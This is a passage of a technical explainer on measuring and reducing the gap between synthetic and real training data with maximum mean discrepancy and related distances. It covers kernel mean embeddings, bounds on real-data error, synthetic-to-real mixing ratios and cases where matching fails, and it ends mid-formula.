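# Matching Synthetic Data to Real Data with Maximum Mean Discrepancy and Related Measures

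## What it means to match synthetic data to real data

Synthetic data are training examples that come from a generative model or a simulator rather than from the real world. They help when real examples are scarce, expensive to label or too private to share, and they cost little once the generator exists. But a generator's output follows its own distribution, which differs slightly or greatly from that of the data the trained model will be used on. Matching means measuring that difference as a number, called a discrepancy, and then reducing it. The most common choice of discrepancy is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions using averages over samples from each.

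Differences between synthetic and real data can make a model trained on synthetic data fail on real data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen openly available text-to-image models, released between 2022 and 2025, as sources of training data for sorting photographs into 200 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each text-to-image model generated a training set using the class names as prompts. A ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, was then trained on that set alone and tested on real photographs. The network classified 73.0% of the test photographs correctly after training on real images, but only 45.5% after training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the generators. With Qwen-Image, which came out in August 2025 and makes much more polished pictures, it classified 9.9% correctly. That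 network had still learned to recognise the classes in Qwen-Image's pictures, since it scored 97.9% on new ones.

Much of the problem was a lack of variety. The images in the weakest training sets resembled only a few kinds of real photograph, and many other kinds had no similar generated image. Prompting with detailed captions that a language model had written from the real photographs increased both variety and accuracy, though fine texture was still wrong.

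It would be a mistake to conclude that generated images are bad training data in general. Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026), in *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, trained their generator on the target dataset itself, a 100-class part of ImageNet, and steered each generated image with the feature vector of a real one. A ResNet-50 reached 77.3% on the real training set and between 66% and 71% on a synthetic set of equal size, depending on the network that supplied the feature vectors and on whether they filtered the images. With four times as many synthetic images it reached 79.3%. Image for image the synthetic data were worth less, and quantity made up for it. (Mixup, which blends pairs of real images and needs no generator, reached 81.6%.)

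The size of the discrepancy seems to account for some of this variation. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) added generated images to real training sets across six datasets, four generators and four classifiers. Test accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. The added images helped most where the classifiers could detect only a small discrepancy between generated and real data and where the classifier trained on real data alone still had room to improve. On five of the six datasets, generators with a larger estimated discrepancy tended to help less. Four generators are weak evidence for a trend, and ordinary augmentation of the real images also achieved most of the largest gains. Still, this is the pattern we would expect if reducing the discrepancy made synthetic data more useful.

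### Two distributions and two errors

Let P be the real distribution, from which the model will draw its cases in use, and Q the synthetic distribution, which the generator or simulator produces. Both are distributions of labelled examples (x, c), an input x with its label c. The learner h is the classifier, detector or policy that trains on the data. Its real error is its expected loss on P, and its synthetic error is its expected loss on Q:

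R_P(h) = E_P ℓ(h(x), c)  and  R_Q(h) = E_Q ℓ(h(x), c).

Here E_P is the average over draws from P, and ℓ is the loss. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the two errors are plain error rates. For the network trained on Qwen-Image pictures, the estimated synthetic error was 2.1% and the estimated real error was 90.1%.

Training on synthetic data lowers R_Q, but the user wants R_P to be low. Matching is meant to bring Q close enough to P that lowering R_Q also lowers R_P. Some theorems bound the gap between the two errors by a distance between the distributions.

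In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) recreated photographs from eight ImageNet classes with four recent image generators. A network trained to tell the real photographs from the recreations did so almost perfectly, so by that measure P and Q were far apart. They then trained 90 different architectures on the synthetic images alone. Within each generator, architectures with higher error on synthetic images also tended to have higher error on real ones, with a squared correlation as high as 0.92. Ordinary networks evidently learn in a way that lets them ignore many of the differences a dedicated detector picks up. A useful discrepancy therefore has to measure how far apart P and Q are, not just whether they differ, and it matters a good deal which differences it counts.

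### Average features, kernels and MMD

Nobody can write down a formula for the probability of a photograph, and many generators and simulators have no computable density either. The comparison of real and synthetic data therefore has to use samples, and the easiest thing to compute from a sample is an average.

Suppose a simulator of some instrument gets the average reading right but the scatter wrong. Real readings follow P = N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and simulated readings follow Q = N(0, 4), which is twice as wide. Both means are 0, so comparing them does not reveal the fault. Comparing the averages of x² as well does reveal it, because the average of x² is 1 under P and 4 under Q. The pairs of averages are then (0, 1) and (0, 4), which are 3 apart. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher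 and colleagues, 2024) introduces MMD this way, as the distance between the averages of a list of features φ(x) under the two distributions.

A distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 but a different shape from P would still pass both checks. Adding x³ and x⁴ helps, but to catch every possible difference the list would have to go on forever. Kernels make an infinite list manageable. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that scores the similarity of two points and equals the inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ of their feature vectors. The feature φ(x) = x gives the linear kernel k(x, y) = xy. The pair (x, x²) gives xy + x²y². The Gaussian kernel,

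k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

corresponds to an infinite list of features. It equals 1 when the points coincide, about 0.61 when they lie one σ apart and about 0.01 at three σ. The length σ is the bandwidth, and it sets how near two points must be to count as similar. As Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, explain, any positive definite function (one whose table of pairwise scores behaves like a table of inner products) comes with some feature space of this kind, so nobody ever has to write φ out.

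The average feature vector of a distribution, μ_P = E_P φ(x), is its mean embedding. It turns a whole distribution into a single point in feature space. MMD is the distance between two such points, MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. Squaring and expanding gives

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩.

An inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products over independent draws, and the inner product of two feature vectors is the kernel. The features therefore drop out:

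MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. (From here on y is a synthetic input and not a label.) The first term is the average similarity of real points to one another, the second that of synthetic points to one another, and the third, which enters with a minus sign, the similarity across the two groups. If P and Q are the same, the three averages coincide and the total is zero. With finite samples, averages over pairs of sampled points take the place of the expectations.

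The second term is relevant to the Qwen-Image result because it raises MMD when synthetic images lack variety, even if every image is good. A generator that produced the same flawless photograph every time might do well on the cross term, but its outputs would be as similar to one another as possible, so the second term would be at its maximum.

For the simulated instrument the whole calculation fits on a few lines. The difference of two independent normal variables with mean 0 is itself normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs. If that sum is s², the average of the Gaussian kernel is σ/√(σ² + s²), one of the formulas that Briol, Gessner and colleagues (2025), in *A Dictionary of Closed-Form Kernel Mean Embeddings*, collect. With bandwidth σ = 1:

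- real with real, s² = 1 + 1: 1/√3 = 0.577
- synthetic with synthetic, s² = 4 + 4: 1/√9 = 0.333
- real with synthetic, s² = 1 + 4: 1/√6 = 0.408

So MMD² = 0.577 + 0.333 − 2 × 0.408 = 0.094, and MMD itself is about 0.31.

MMD comes from statistics. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) brought together work from 2006 and 2007 on testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. One application was checking whether gene-expression measurements from different laboratories could be analyzed together.

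### The largest gap and the witness function

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" refers to a second definition, equivalent to the first. Take a function f and compare its average on real data with its average on synthetic data. If the averages differ, so do the distributions. MMD is the largest such gap over a certain family of functions:

MMD(P, Q) = max over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of ( E_P f(x) − E_Q f(y) ).

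The family consists of weighted sums of the features, f(t) = ⟨f, φ(t)⟩, whose weight vector has length at most 1. This set is the unit ball of the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The two definitions agree because the average of f under P is ⟨f, μ_P⟩, so the gap is ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩. This is largest when f has length 1 and points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q, and its value is then ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

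The limit on f is needed because the gap is estimated from finite samples. Over all bounded continuous functions, the gap between two distributions would be zero only if they were identical. But even for two finite samples from the same distribution, there is nearly always a wiggly function that is 1 on every point of the first and 0 on every point of the second. The unit ball excludes such functions by forcing f to be smooth. For the Gaussian kernel, f(x) and f(y) can differ by at most √(2 − 2k(x, y)), which is 0.1 for points a tenth of a bandwidth apart. Bounds on real error also use this definition of MMD, with the learner's loss as f.

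The function that attains the maximum is the witness function. Up to a scale factor it is

w(t) = E k(x, t) − E k(y, t),

the average similarity of the point t to real data minus its average similarity to synthetic data. It is positive where real data are more plentiful and negative where synthetic data are, after some blurring by the kernel. For the instrument, w(t) = 0.707 exp(−t²/4) − 0.447 exp(−t²/10). It peaks at 0.26 in the centre, where the simulator produces too few readings, crosses zero near ±1.75 and reaches its lowest value, −0.11, near ±3.0, where the simulator produces too many. The densities themselves cross at ±1.36, and the gap between 1.36 and 1.75 is the blurring.

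So the witness gives a map, where MMD gives only a total. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, puts the map to work in scoring single events by their contribution to the total. It also points out a difference in scale that matters for synthetic data. If a fraction ε of one distribution is foreign to the other, the witness changes in proportion to ε but MMD² in proportion to ε². Suppose that a generator reproduces everything except a rare kind of case that makes up 1% of the real data. Compared with a generator that produces none of the real cases but this rare kind's opposite number, the effect on MMD² would be

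ten thousand times smaller: MMD²(P, Q) is then 0.0001 times the MMD² between the missing cases and everything else.

### Linear and characteristic kernels

With the linear kernel, MMD is just the distance between the two means, so it is 0 for the instrument and for any simulator whose mean is right. A polynomial kernel of degree two also compares the variances, which is enough here. But as Gretton and colleagues note, it cannot distinguish two distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tail weights. They illustrate this with a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With a Gaussian kernel, the witness function was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

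A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, which means that the mean embedding preserves everything about a distribution. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic on ordinary vector spaces. This property guarantees that MMD is above zero whenever P and Q differ, but not by how much. For the instrument, the Gaussian kernel gives MMD² = 0.094 at bandwidth 1, but 0.017 at bandwidth 0.1 and 0.0006 at bandwidth 10. Hardly any two points count as similar at a very small bandwidth, and all of them do at a very large one, so in both cases the three averages in MMD² tend to cancel. Values from different kernels aren't comparable either, since the features (x, x²) gave MMD² = 9 for the same two distributions.

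The guarantee also holds only in the space where the kernel operates. For images, that space is usually the output of an encoder, a pretrained network that turns each image into a feature vector. Two different sets of images can have the same distribution of feature vectors.

### Three places to minimise the discrepancy

The real data are fixed, so we can change only Q or the space in which we compare it with P. That leaves three places to make changes.

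One way to match synthetic data to real data is to adjust the generator's weights. The generator produces a batch of examples, the training procedure computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between that batch and a batch of real data, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it. The improved generator can then produce any number of examples.

One can also adjust the synthetic examples themselves, by selecting among them, weighting them, or moving them directly. Briol and colleagues describe kernel herding, which builds a set point by point so that the plain average of its feature vectors comes as close as possible to the mean embedding of the target distribution. When the points are free to move, gradient descent on MMD² moves each one uphill on the witness function, towards regions where the synthetic set has too few points relative to the real data. But in the instrument example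 at bandwidth 1, only synthetic readings within about 3.0 of zero correctly move inwards. The 13% that lie further out move away from the real data, because there the repulsion between synthetic points outweighs the attraction of real ones. At bandwidth 3, only about one reading in 300 moves away.

The remaining place to match synthetic and real data is in the learner's features, which leaves the data unchanged. The learner trains on labelled synthetic examples as usual, with an extra penalty on the MMD between its internal features for real and synthetic inputs, so that the part of the network that makes the final decision receives similar features from both. In its basic form, the penalty requires real inputs but no labels for them.

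## What a small discrepancy guarantees about error on real data

A small MMD limits how much worse a learner can do on real data than on synthetic data if two conditions hold. The label must depend on the input in the same way under P and Q, and the learner's loss must not change too sharply from one input to the next. The proof takes one line, and most of the difficulty comes from the second condition.

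### The kernel-norm bound

Fix a trained learner h. Let g(x) be its loss at the input x, averaged over the possible labels if x can have more than one. The learner and (by assumption) the labelling rule are the same for real and synthetic inputs, so g is a single function and the two errors are its averages under P and under Q. Suppose that g belongs to the kernel's function space and has norm at most B there. Then

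R_P(h) − R_Q(h) = ⟨g, μ_P − μ_Q⟩ ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖ ≤ B × MMD(P, Q).

The equality holds because the average of g under a distribution is the inner product of g with that distribution's mean embedding. The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, by which an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (Redko, Habrard and Sebban, 2016) uses the same step in a longer proof, with the norm of the loss set to at most 1.

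Suppose that matching has reduced MMD² to a seemingly small 0.003. MMD is then about 0.055, and with B = 5 the bound allows a gap of 0.27, so a learner with 5% synthetic error could have 32% real error. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, MMD would have to be 0.01, which means reducing MMD² by a further factor of thirty, to 0.0001.

We can compare the bound with a true gap using the simulated instrument, where P = N(0, 1) and Q = N(0, 4). A learner that does worst on readings near zero might have loss g(t) = exp(−t²/2). At bandwidth 1 this is the kernel function k(t, 0), which has norm exactly 1. The learner's error is 0.447 on synthetic data and 0.707 on real data, because the simulator produces too few readings near zero. The gap is 0.26 and the bound is 0.31, so the bound is fairly tight here.

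If the labelling rules differ, the bound needs another term. For an error rate, this term is at most the probability that the two rules give a real input different labels. Alternatively, one can match the datasets class by class. If each class c has the same frequency π_c in both datasets, applying the same proof within each class shows that the gap is at most the sum of π_c B_c MMD(P_c, Q_c), where P_c and Q_c are the inputs of class c and B_c is the norm of the loss on that class. This version doesn't assume a shared labelling rule, but it needs labelled real data.

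### Who has to know B

Using the guarantee requires knowing B for the trained learner. Low synthetic error is not enough, because ordinary training on Q does nothing to keep B small.

B also depends strongly on how sharp the loss is. With the same instrument and Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the bump in the loss can be narrowed by lowering τ in g(t) = exp(−t²/2τ²). The squared norm of g is τ²/√(2τ² − 1) if τ is above 0.707, and infinite otherwise. At τ = 0.75 the norm is 1.26 and the bound allows a gap of 0.39. At τ = 0.70 there is no finite B, so the bound puts no limit on the gap. The true gap barely changes, from 0.26 at τ = 1 to 0.25 at τ = 0.75 and 0.24 at τ = 0.70.

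Changing the bandwidth doesn't help either, because B and MMD both depend on the kernel. For the original loss with τ = 1, a bandwidth of 0.1 gives an MMD of 0.13 and a norm of 2.7, so the bound loosens slightly to 0.34. A bandwidth of 10 gives an MMD of only 0.024, but the loss then has infinite norm, and the true gap is still 0.26, more than ten times the MMD. A small MMD is easy to get with a very wide kernel and guarantees little about the error on real data.

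The problem is worse for classifiers, because the error on an example jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and a Gaussian kernel's function space contains only continuous functions. Even a smooth loss that climbs from 0 to 1 within a tenth of a bandwidth has B of at least 10. Functions in this space also have derivatives of every order, whereas ReLU networks are piecewise linear, with kinks where the pieces meet. Strictly speaking, B is therefore usually infinite for such a network when the kernel acts on its inputs.

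The standard fix is to replace g with a smoother function that stays within ε of it everywhere and has norm B. The gap is then at most B × MMD + 2ε. But a smaller ε requires a larger B, and nobody knows how fast B grows as ε shrinks for a deep network.

Part of B can be computed only for kernel methods. There the learner is a weighted sum of kernel functions, so its norm follows from the weights, and ridge regression penalises that norm directly. Redko and colleagues use this to show that, for losses of the form |h(x) − f(x)|^q, where h is the learner and f is the true labelling rule, the norm of the loss is at most ‖h − f‖^q. But this bound still depends on f, which the learner is trying to find. Testing the learner on labelled real data would also give an estimate of the gap, but would make the bound unnecessary.

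So the bound is best read as advice to reduce MMD and, equally, to keep the learner's loss smooth on the scale of the kernel.

### Replacing the shared rule with a joint error

The older theory of learning across domains did not assume that the labelling rules agree, so its error bound included a term that cannot be observed.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers with two labels. Let H be the class of classifiers from which training chooses. The HΔH-divergence looks at pairs of classifiers h and h′ in H and at how often the two disagree:

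d_HΔH(P, Q) = 2 max | P[h ≠ h′] − Q[h ≠ h′] |,

where the maximum runs over all such pairs. Next, let h* be the classifier in H with the lowest sum of real and synthetic error, and call that sum λ, the joint error. For every h in H,

R_P(h) ≤ R_P(h*) + P[h ≠ h*]
≤ R_P(h*) + Q[h ≠ h*] + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q)
≤ R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*) + R_Q(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q)
= R_Q(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

The first and third steps use the triangle inequality. If h disagrees with the labels, then either h* also disagrees with them or h disagrees with h*. The second step follows from the definition of the divergence.

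The synthetic error is the only one of the three terms that is easy to measure, because the generator can supply as many labelled test examples as needed.

The divergence doesn't depend on labels, but it is hard to estimate. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a simpler, related divergence by training a classifier to tell real inputs from synthetic ones. The estimate is 2 if the classifier makes no errors and 0 if it does no better than guessing. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable in general, so this method gives a lower limit on the divergence, whereas the error bound requires an upper limit.

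There is also a charge for finite samples:

4 √( (2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ).

Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible H is. Their experiments used linear classifiers with V = 1,601 and had at least 5,000 unlabelled documents per domain. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 9.7, while an error rate can be at most 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million inputs from each distribution.

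Nobody can measure the joint error, λ, without labelled real data. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that anyone with enough real labels to estimate it would not need to train on the other domain. They took λ to be negligible for their own task, judging whether Amazon product reviews were positive or negative, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same across products.

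On that task, the theory was more useful for comparing training sets than for guaranteeing low error. Classifiers were tested on clothing reviews, and those trained on reviews of more distant kinds of product had higher error. But for books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the computed bound was higher than the error rate of random guessing.

The bound is uninformative for modern image classifiers. Odunlami and colleagues showed that a classifier can have at most 0.5% error on generated images and 99.25% error on the real photographs they imitate. The bound must hold for that classifier too, so ½ d_HΔH + λ is at least 0.98 for any class H that contains it. The bound therefore cannot guarantee an error below 98% on real images for any classifier in H, even though ordinary training does not typically produce such a bad one. The divergence reflects every difference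 between generated and real images that some classifier in H could exploit, and a deep network could exploit nearly all of them.

### Other distances in the same place

The four-step proof works with any distance that controls the second step, and several of the later bounds amount to a new choice there.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replaced disagreement with the loss the user cares about. Their discrepancy distance is the largest value, over pairs h and h′ in H, of |E_P ℓ(h(x), h′(x)) − E_Q ℓ(h(x), h′(x))|. For error rates, it equals ½ d_HΔH. For a regression loss, it gives larger differences in predictions more weight. They showed how to estimate it from finite samples and gave algorithms for minimising it. The loss has to satisfy the triangle inequality, which squared error does not. The squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, which is more than the sum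 of the squared errors between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2. With squared loss, the amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of training examples.

A similar bound holds for MMD. If B now limits the norm of the loss between h and h*, then R_P(h) ≤ R_Q(h) + B × MMD(P, Q) + λ. *Theoretical Guarantees for Domain Adaptation with Hierarchical Optimal Transport* (2022) credits a bound of this type to Redko in 2015. Unlike the one-line version, it doesn't assume a shared labelling rule, but it adds the joint error. MMD is much the easiest of these distances to compute from samples because it needs no search over classifiers, but the bound again depends on the unknown B.

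The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance that synthetic points must move to turn Q into P. If the loss g changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving each synthetic point to its real partner changes its loss by at most L times the distance moved, so the gap is at most L × W₁(P, Q). For the instrument, W₁ is 0.80 and the loss exp(−t²/2) has L = 0.61, which gives a bound of 0.48, looser than the 0.31 from MMD. But the Wasserstein bound still applies to some sharper losses for which MMD gives none. With τ = 0.5, it is 0.97, though this is too loose to be much use when the gap is 0.20. Odunlami and colleagues prove that there is no guarantee without a limit on L.

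Redko and colleagues use a Wasserstein distance, W₁, in which the distance between two points is the distance between their kernel features. Their derivation goes through the MMD step. Because the length of an average vector is at most the average length of the vectors, this W₁ is never smaller than MMD with the same kernel, so the MMD bound is at least as tight. They argue for the Wasserstein distance mainly because it takes account of the geometry of the data and comes with a transport plan, which matches each synthetic point to real ones.

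They also find a danger in the transport plan. Moving synthetic points until W₁ is small can send a positive and a negative example to the same place, where no classifier can separate them. In the extreme case, it can move the positives onto the real negatives. The distance term shrinks while λ grows. Their remedy is a penalty that discourages the plan from sending different classes to the same real point. Anyone who moves synthetic data, or trains a generator, to match only the inputs runs the same risk and should keep track of the labels.

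### How much synthetic data to mix with real data

Many practitioners have some labelled real data, and for them the question is how much weight to give synthetic data rather than whether to use it. A combined loss can weight the average loss on N real examples by α and the average loss on M synthetic examples by 1 − α.

Ben-David and colleagues derived the best α from their bound. Training on real data alone leaves an error that shrinks like √(V/N). Training on synthetic data alone leaves an error of the order of A, the divergence plus the joint error, however many examples there are. Once N exceeds V/A², the best α is 1 and synthetic data can only hurt. With V = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values close to those of their review data, the cut-off is 3,130 real examples. Below the cut-off, the best α is between 0 and 1. For 1,000 real and 10,000 synthetic examples it is 0.27, so each real example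 counts nearly four times as much as a synthetic one. In their experiments, the α that minimised the bound gave a low error each time.

This recipe turns odd when synthetic data are free. As M grows without limit, the best α goes to 0 below the cut-off and stays at 1 above it. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, found the same behaviour when all examples simply go into one pool with equal weight. A standard bound then adds two terms to the training error,

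c/√(N(1 + ρ)) + D · ρ/(1 + ρ),

where ρ = M/N is the synthetic-to-real ratio, c is a constant and D is the largest gap between real and synthetic error over the learner's class. To see what happens, write u = 1/√(1 + ρ). The sum becomes (c/√N) u + D (1 − u²), which curves downwards in u, so its minimum must lie at one end. Either use no synthetic data (if D is at least c/√N) or use as much as possible. Practice does not look like this. Some synthetic data often help and too much hurts.

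Shidani and colleagues get an optimum in the middle by treating the generator as a regulariser, something that pulls the learner towards a default answer. In their first model the learner is a kernel regression that fits N noisy real examples and pays a penalty for straying from a function g that stands for the generator. With g = 0 this is ordinary ridge regression. More weight on the penalty makes the learner less sensitive to noise in the real data but copies more of the generator's mistakes. The best ratio comes out proportional to

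((1 + σ²/D_g) / N)^s,

where σ² is the noise in the real labels, D_g measures how far g is from the truth, and s is close to ¼ for smooth kernels. So a worse generator or more real data means a lower ratio. Ten times as many real examples call for only about five or six times as many synthetic ones.

The step from a large synthetic sample to this penalty is weak because it assumes that the average squared difference between two functions equals the squared kernel norm of that difference, up to constants. This is true if the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how much weight it gives to each component of a function, all stay above some positive number, but the theorem assumes that they fall towards zero.

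Their second result covers more kinds of learner and uses algorithmic stability. A training method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the loss anywhere. For losses that are smooth and strongly convex in the prediction, and predictors with a limited rate of change, the expected real error is at most a constant times

R* + (1 − α) ξ W₂(P, Q) + α C Δ^{2/(d* + 2)}.

R* is the lowest real error in the class, W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that uses squared distances, ξ and C are constants, and d* is the intrinsic dimension of the real data. Δ is the sum of three pieces, proportional to R*/(1 − α), 1/((1 − α)N) and W₂. Putting more weight on synthetic data makes the middle term larger and the last one smaller, which gives the U shape. If W₂ is zero, all the weight should go to synthetic data. In high dimension, the last term changes little as Δ shrinks. With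 d* = 20 the exponent is 1/11, so Δ would have to shrink about two thousandfold to halve that term.

An upper bound with a minimum in the middle does not prove that the error has one, so the evidence for it comes largely from experiments. In the main experiment, Shidani and colleagues trained a network to segment multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using 100 real scans (about 4,500 slices) and adding synthetic slices from a diffusion model at ratios from 0.25 to 8. Adding real slices steadily lowered the validation loss, while adding synthetic slices lowered it and then raised it again. When they deliberately made the generator worse by stopping its 600-step denoising process 50, 150 or 300 steps early, the U-shaped loss curve became sharper and the best ratio fell.

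The CIFAR-10 experiment, on small photographs in ten classes, started from 500 real images. Accuracy kept rising with the amount of synthetic data when the generator was good, and levelled off or fell when it was poor. These results agree with the theory but do not show a U-shaped error curve for the good generator. In both experiments the diffusion model had learned from separate real images, which someone with only 100 scans or 500 photographs would not have.

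The theory is less convincing as a way to calculate the best ratio of synthetic to real examples. For the brain scans, the formula gave 1.96 when variance was measured on the raw pixel scale, close to the observed best of about 2. After the usual rescaling of the data to unit variance, it gave 0.12. Shidani and colleagues list this as a limitation. A formula whose answer changes sixteenfold with the units can't replace testing the mixtures, though they point out that computing the ratio first could save up to 90% of the 222 GPU-hours those tests took. Their rule of thumb is more usable. It is to start with between one and two synthetic examples per real one, and go higher only with an exceptionally good generator.

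Sometimes the available real data also come from the wrong place, such as another hospital. The bound then depends on how far the synthetic data and the available real data each are from P, and the closer source should get more weight. In an experiment with training scans from one contractor and test scans from another, adding synthetic scans in the second contractor's style improved the result a great deal. Adding noisy versions of those synthetic scans gave worse results than adding more scans from the first contractor.

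### A bound based on the learner's own predictions

All of these distances except HΔH and Mansour's do not depend on the learner. *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the difference in the learner's outputs when only a handful of real images per class are available.

They split the input space into K regions. Within each region that contains real examples, the prediction discrepancy is the average distance between h's output on a real example and its output on a synthetic one. Local robustness is the average distance between h's output at a training example and its output at other points in the same region. Smaller values are better. Their bound on real error is the sum of the synthetic error, these two quantities (averaged over regions and multiplied by a constant that depends on the loss), a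 correction for regions whose shares of the real and synthetic data differ, and a sampling term.

Unlike MMD, the prediction discrepancy would be above zero even if P and Q were identical, because the learner would still give different outputs to different points in a region. Minimising it therefore makes the learner treat real and synthetic images alike and flattens its outputs within each region. The kernel-norm bound is also tighter for smoother learners, but here the trainer can compute the quantity to reduce.

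The theorem also requires that inputs with similar outputs have similar losses, which fails if two images get the same prediction but have different labels. A learner that always gives the same answer has zero prediction discrepancy and perfect local robustness, yet its real and synthetic errors can differ as widely as the class frequencies do. So each region has to contain images with nearly all the same label, which requires a larger K, and the sampling term grows with √K. Nguyen and colleagues mostly set K to twice the number of classes, with 16 real images per class. The sampling term is then at least 0.42 times the largest possible loss, no matter how many synthetic images one adds. The guarantee is therefore weak, and they accept that parts of the bound are loose.

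They turned the bound into a training method:

1. Fine-tune an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on the few real images and generate 500 images per class.
2. Group the real and synthetic images into regions by K-means clustering.
3. Fine-tune the image encoder of CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and their captions, on the classification loss plus one penalty for prediction discrepancy and one for poor local robustness. The loss on real images counts four times as much as the loss on synthetic ones for nine of the ten datasets, and equally for the other.

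Across ten image datasets, fine-tuning on the real images alone gave an average accuracy of 84.2%. DataDream, the strongest earlier method, which also fine-tunes the generator, reached 86.3%. The new method reached 87.0%, but that figure comes from a single random seed, while the others are averages over three. A lighter version that does not fine-tune the generator and uses only 64 synthetic images per class reached 86.4%.

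Most of this improvement came from the adapted generator's synthetic images, and the two penalties derived from the bound added about one point. On the four datasets used to test the penalties, training on real images alone gave an average accuracy of about 78.5%. With synthetic images, accuracy averaged 83.2% with neither penalty, 84.1% with the discrepancy penalty alone, 83.8% with the robustness penalty alone and 84.2% with both. The gain from synthetic data was largest for photographs of aircraft, where accuracy rose from 59.3% with real images alone to 72.5% without either penalty. Stable Diffusion generates poor images of aircraft without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning it improved accuracy on aircraft by up to seven points.

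## When the discrepancy is small and the error on real data is still high

A model that makes no errors on synthetic data can still fail on real data even when the MMD is zero or close to it, because a small discrepancy is only one of the conditions in the bounds on real error. This can happen when the labels differ between the two datasets, when the classes occur in different proportions, or when the generator never produces some of the real cases.

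### The labels differ

Suppose that P and Q have the same distribution of inputs but opposite labels, so that every input that is positive in the real data is negative in the synthetic data, and vice versa. The MMD between the inputs is 0 for every kernel, but a learner with 0% error on the synthetic data has 100% error on the real data. No amount of unlabelled real data can reveal the problem, because the real inputs have the same distribution as the synthetic ones.

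Matching can produce flipped labels from data that had none. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example on the number line. Synthetic inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Real inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies both sets perfectly. Suppose an encoder adds 1 to every synthetic input and subtracts 1 from every real one. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so any discrepancy between the features is 0. But the synthetic positives now lie above ½ and the real positives below it. At each point a classifier is right about one set and wrong about the other, so its two errors always sum to 1. In the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, the encoder has reduced the divergence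 to 0 but raised the joint error λ from 0 to 1.

Another encoder could add 1 to every synthetic input and map each real input x to 2 − x. The two sets would again fill the same interval, and this time the labels would agree. MMD is 0 for both encoders, so minimising it does not help us choose the right one.

A milder version of the problem could arise when a class name is ambiguous. ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine. Given only the word "crane", a generator might produce an equal mix of birds and machines for each class. If the real data contain as many birds as machines, the inputs match but half the synthetic labels are wrong. This fault shows up in the synthetic error, which cannot fall below 50%, whereas with fully flipped labels the synthetic error looks perfect.

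To detect a label mismatch, the discrepancy has to include the labels. One way is to set k(x, y) to 0 when the two points have different labels. If the labels are flipped and the classes are equally common, MMD² is half the MMD² between the positive and negative inputs, which is large whenever the classes are easy to tell apart. This method needs labelled real data.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that similar inputs and a shared labelling rule do not together guarantee successful learning unless the joint error is also small. Their negative results hold for every algorithm that sees no real labels. They also constructed pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting the training examples to resemble the real inputs greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other.

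### The class proportions differ

Suppose that 50% of the real data and 90% of the synthetic data are positive, and that an encoder has matched the features perfectly. The learner sees only the features, so it predicts "positive" for the same fraction r of both datasets. If a fraction π of a dataset is positive and the learner predicts "positive" for a fraction r, at least |π − r| of its predictions must be wrong. Therefore

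R_Q(h) + R_P(h) ≥ |0.9 − r| + |r − 0.5| ≥ 0.4.

A learner that makes no errors on the synthetic data has r = 0.9, so its error on the real data is at least 40%. For any r, the error on either the synthetic or the real data is at least 20%.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this result for two groups of people in place of real and synthetic data. The earlier bound, from Zhao and colleagues, is

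R_Q(h) + R_P(h) ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²,

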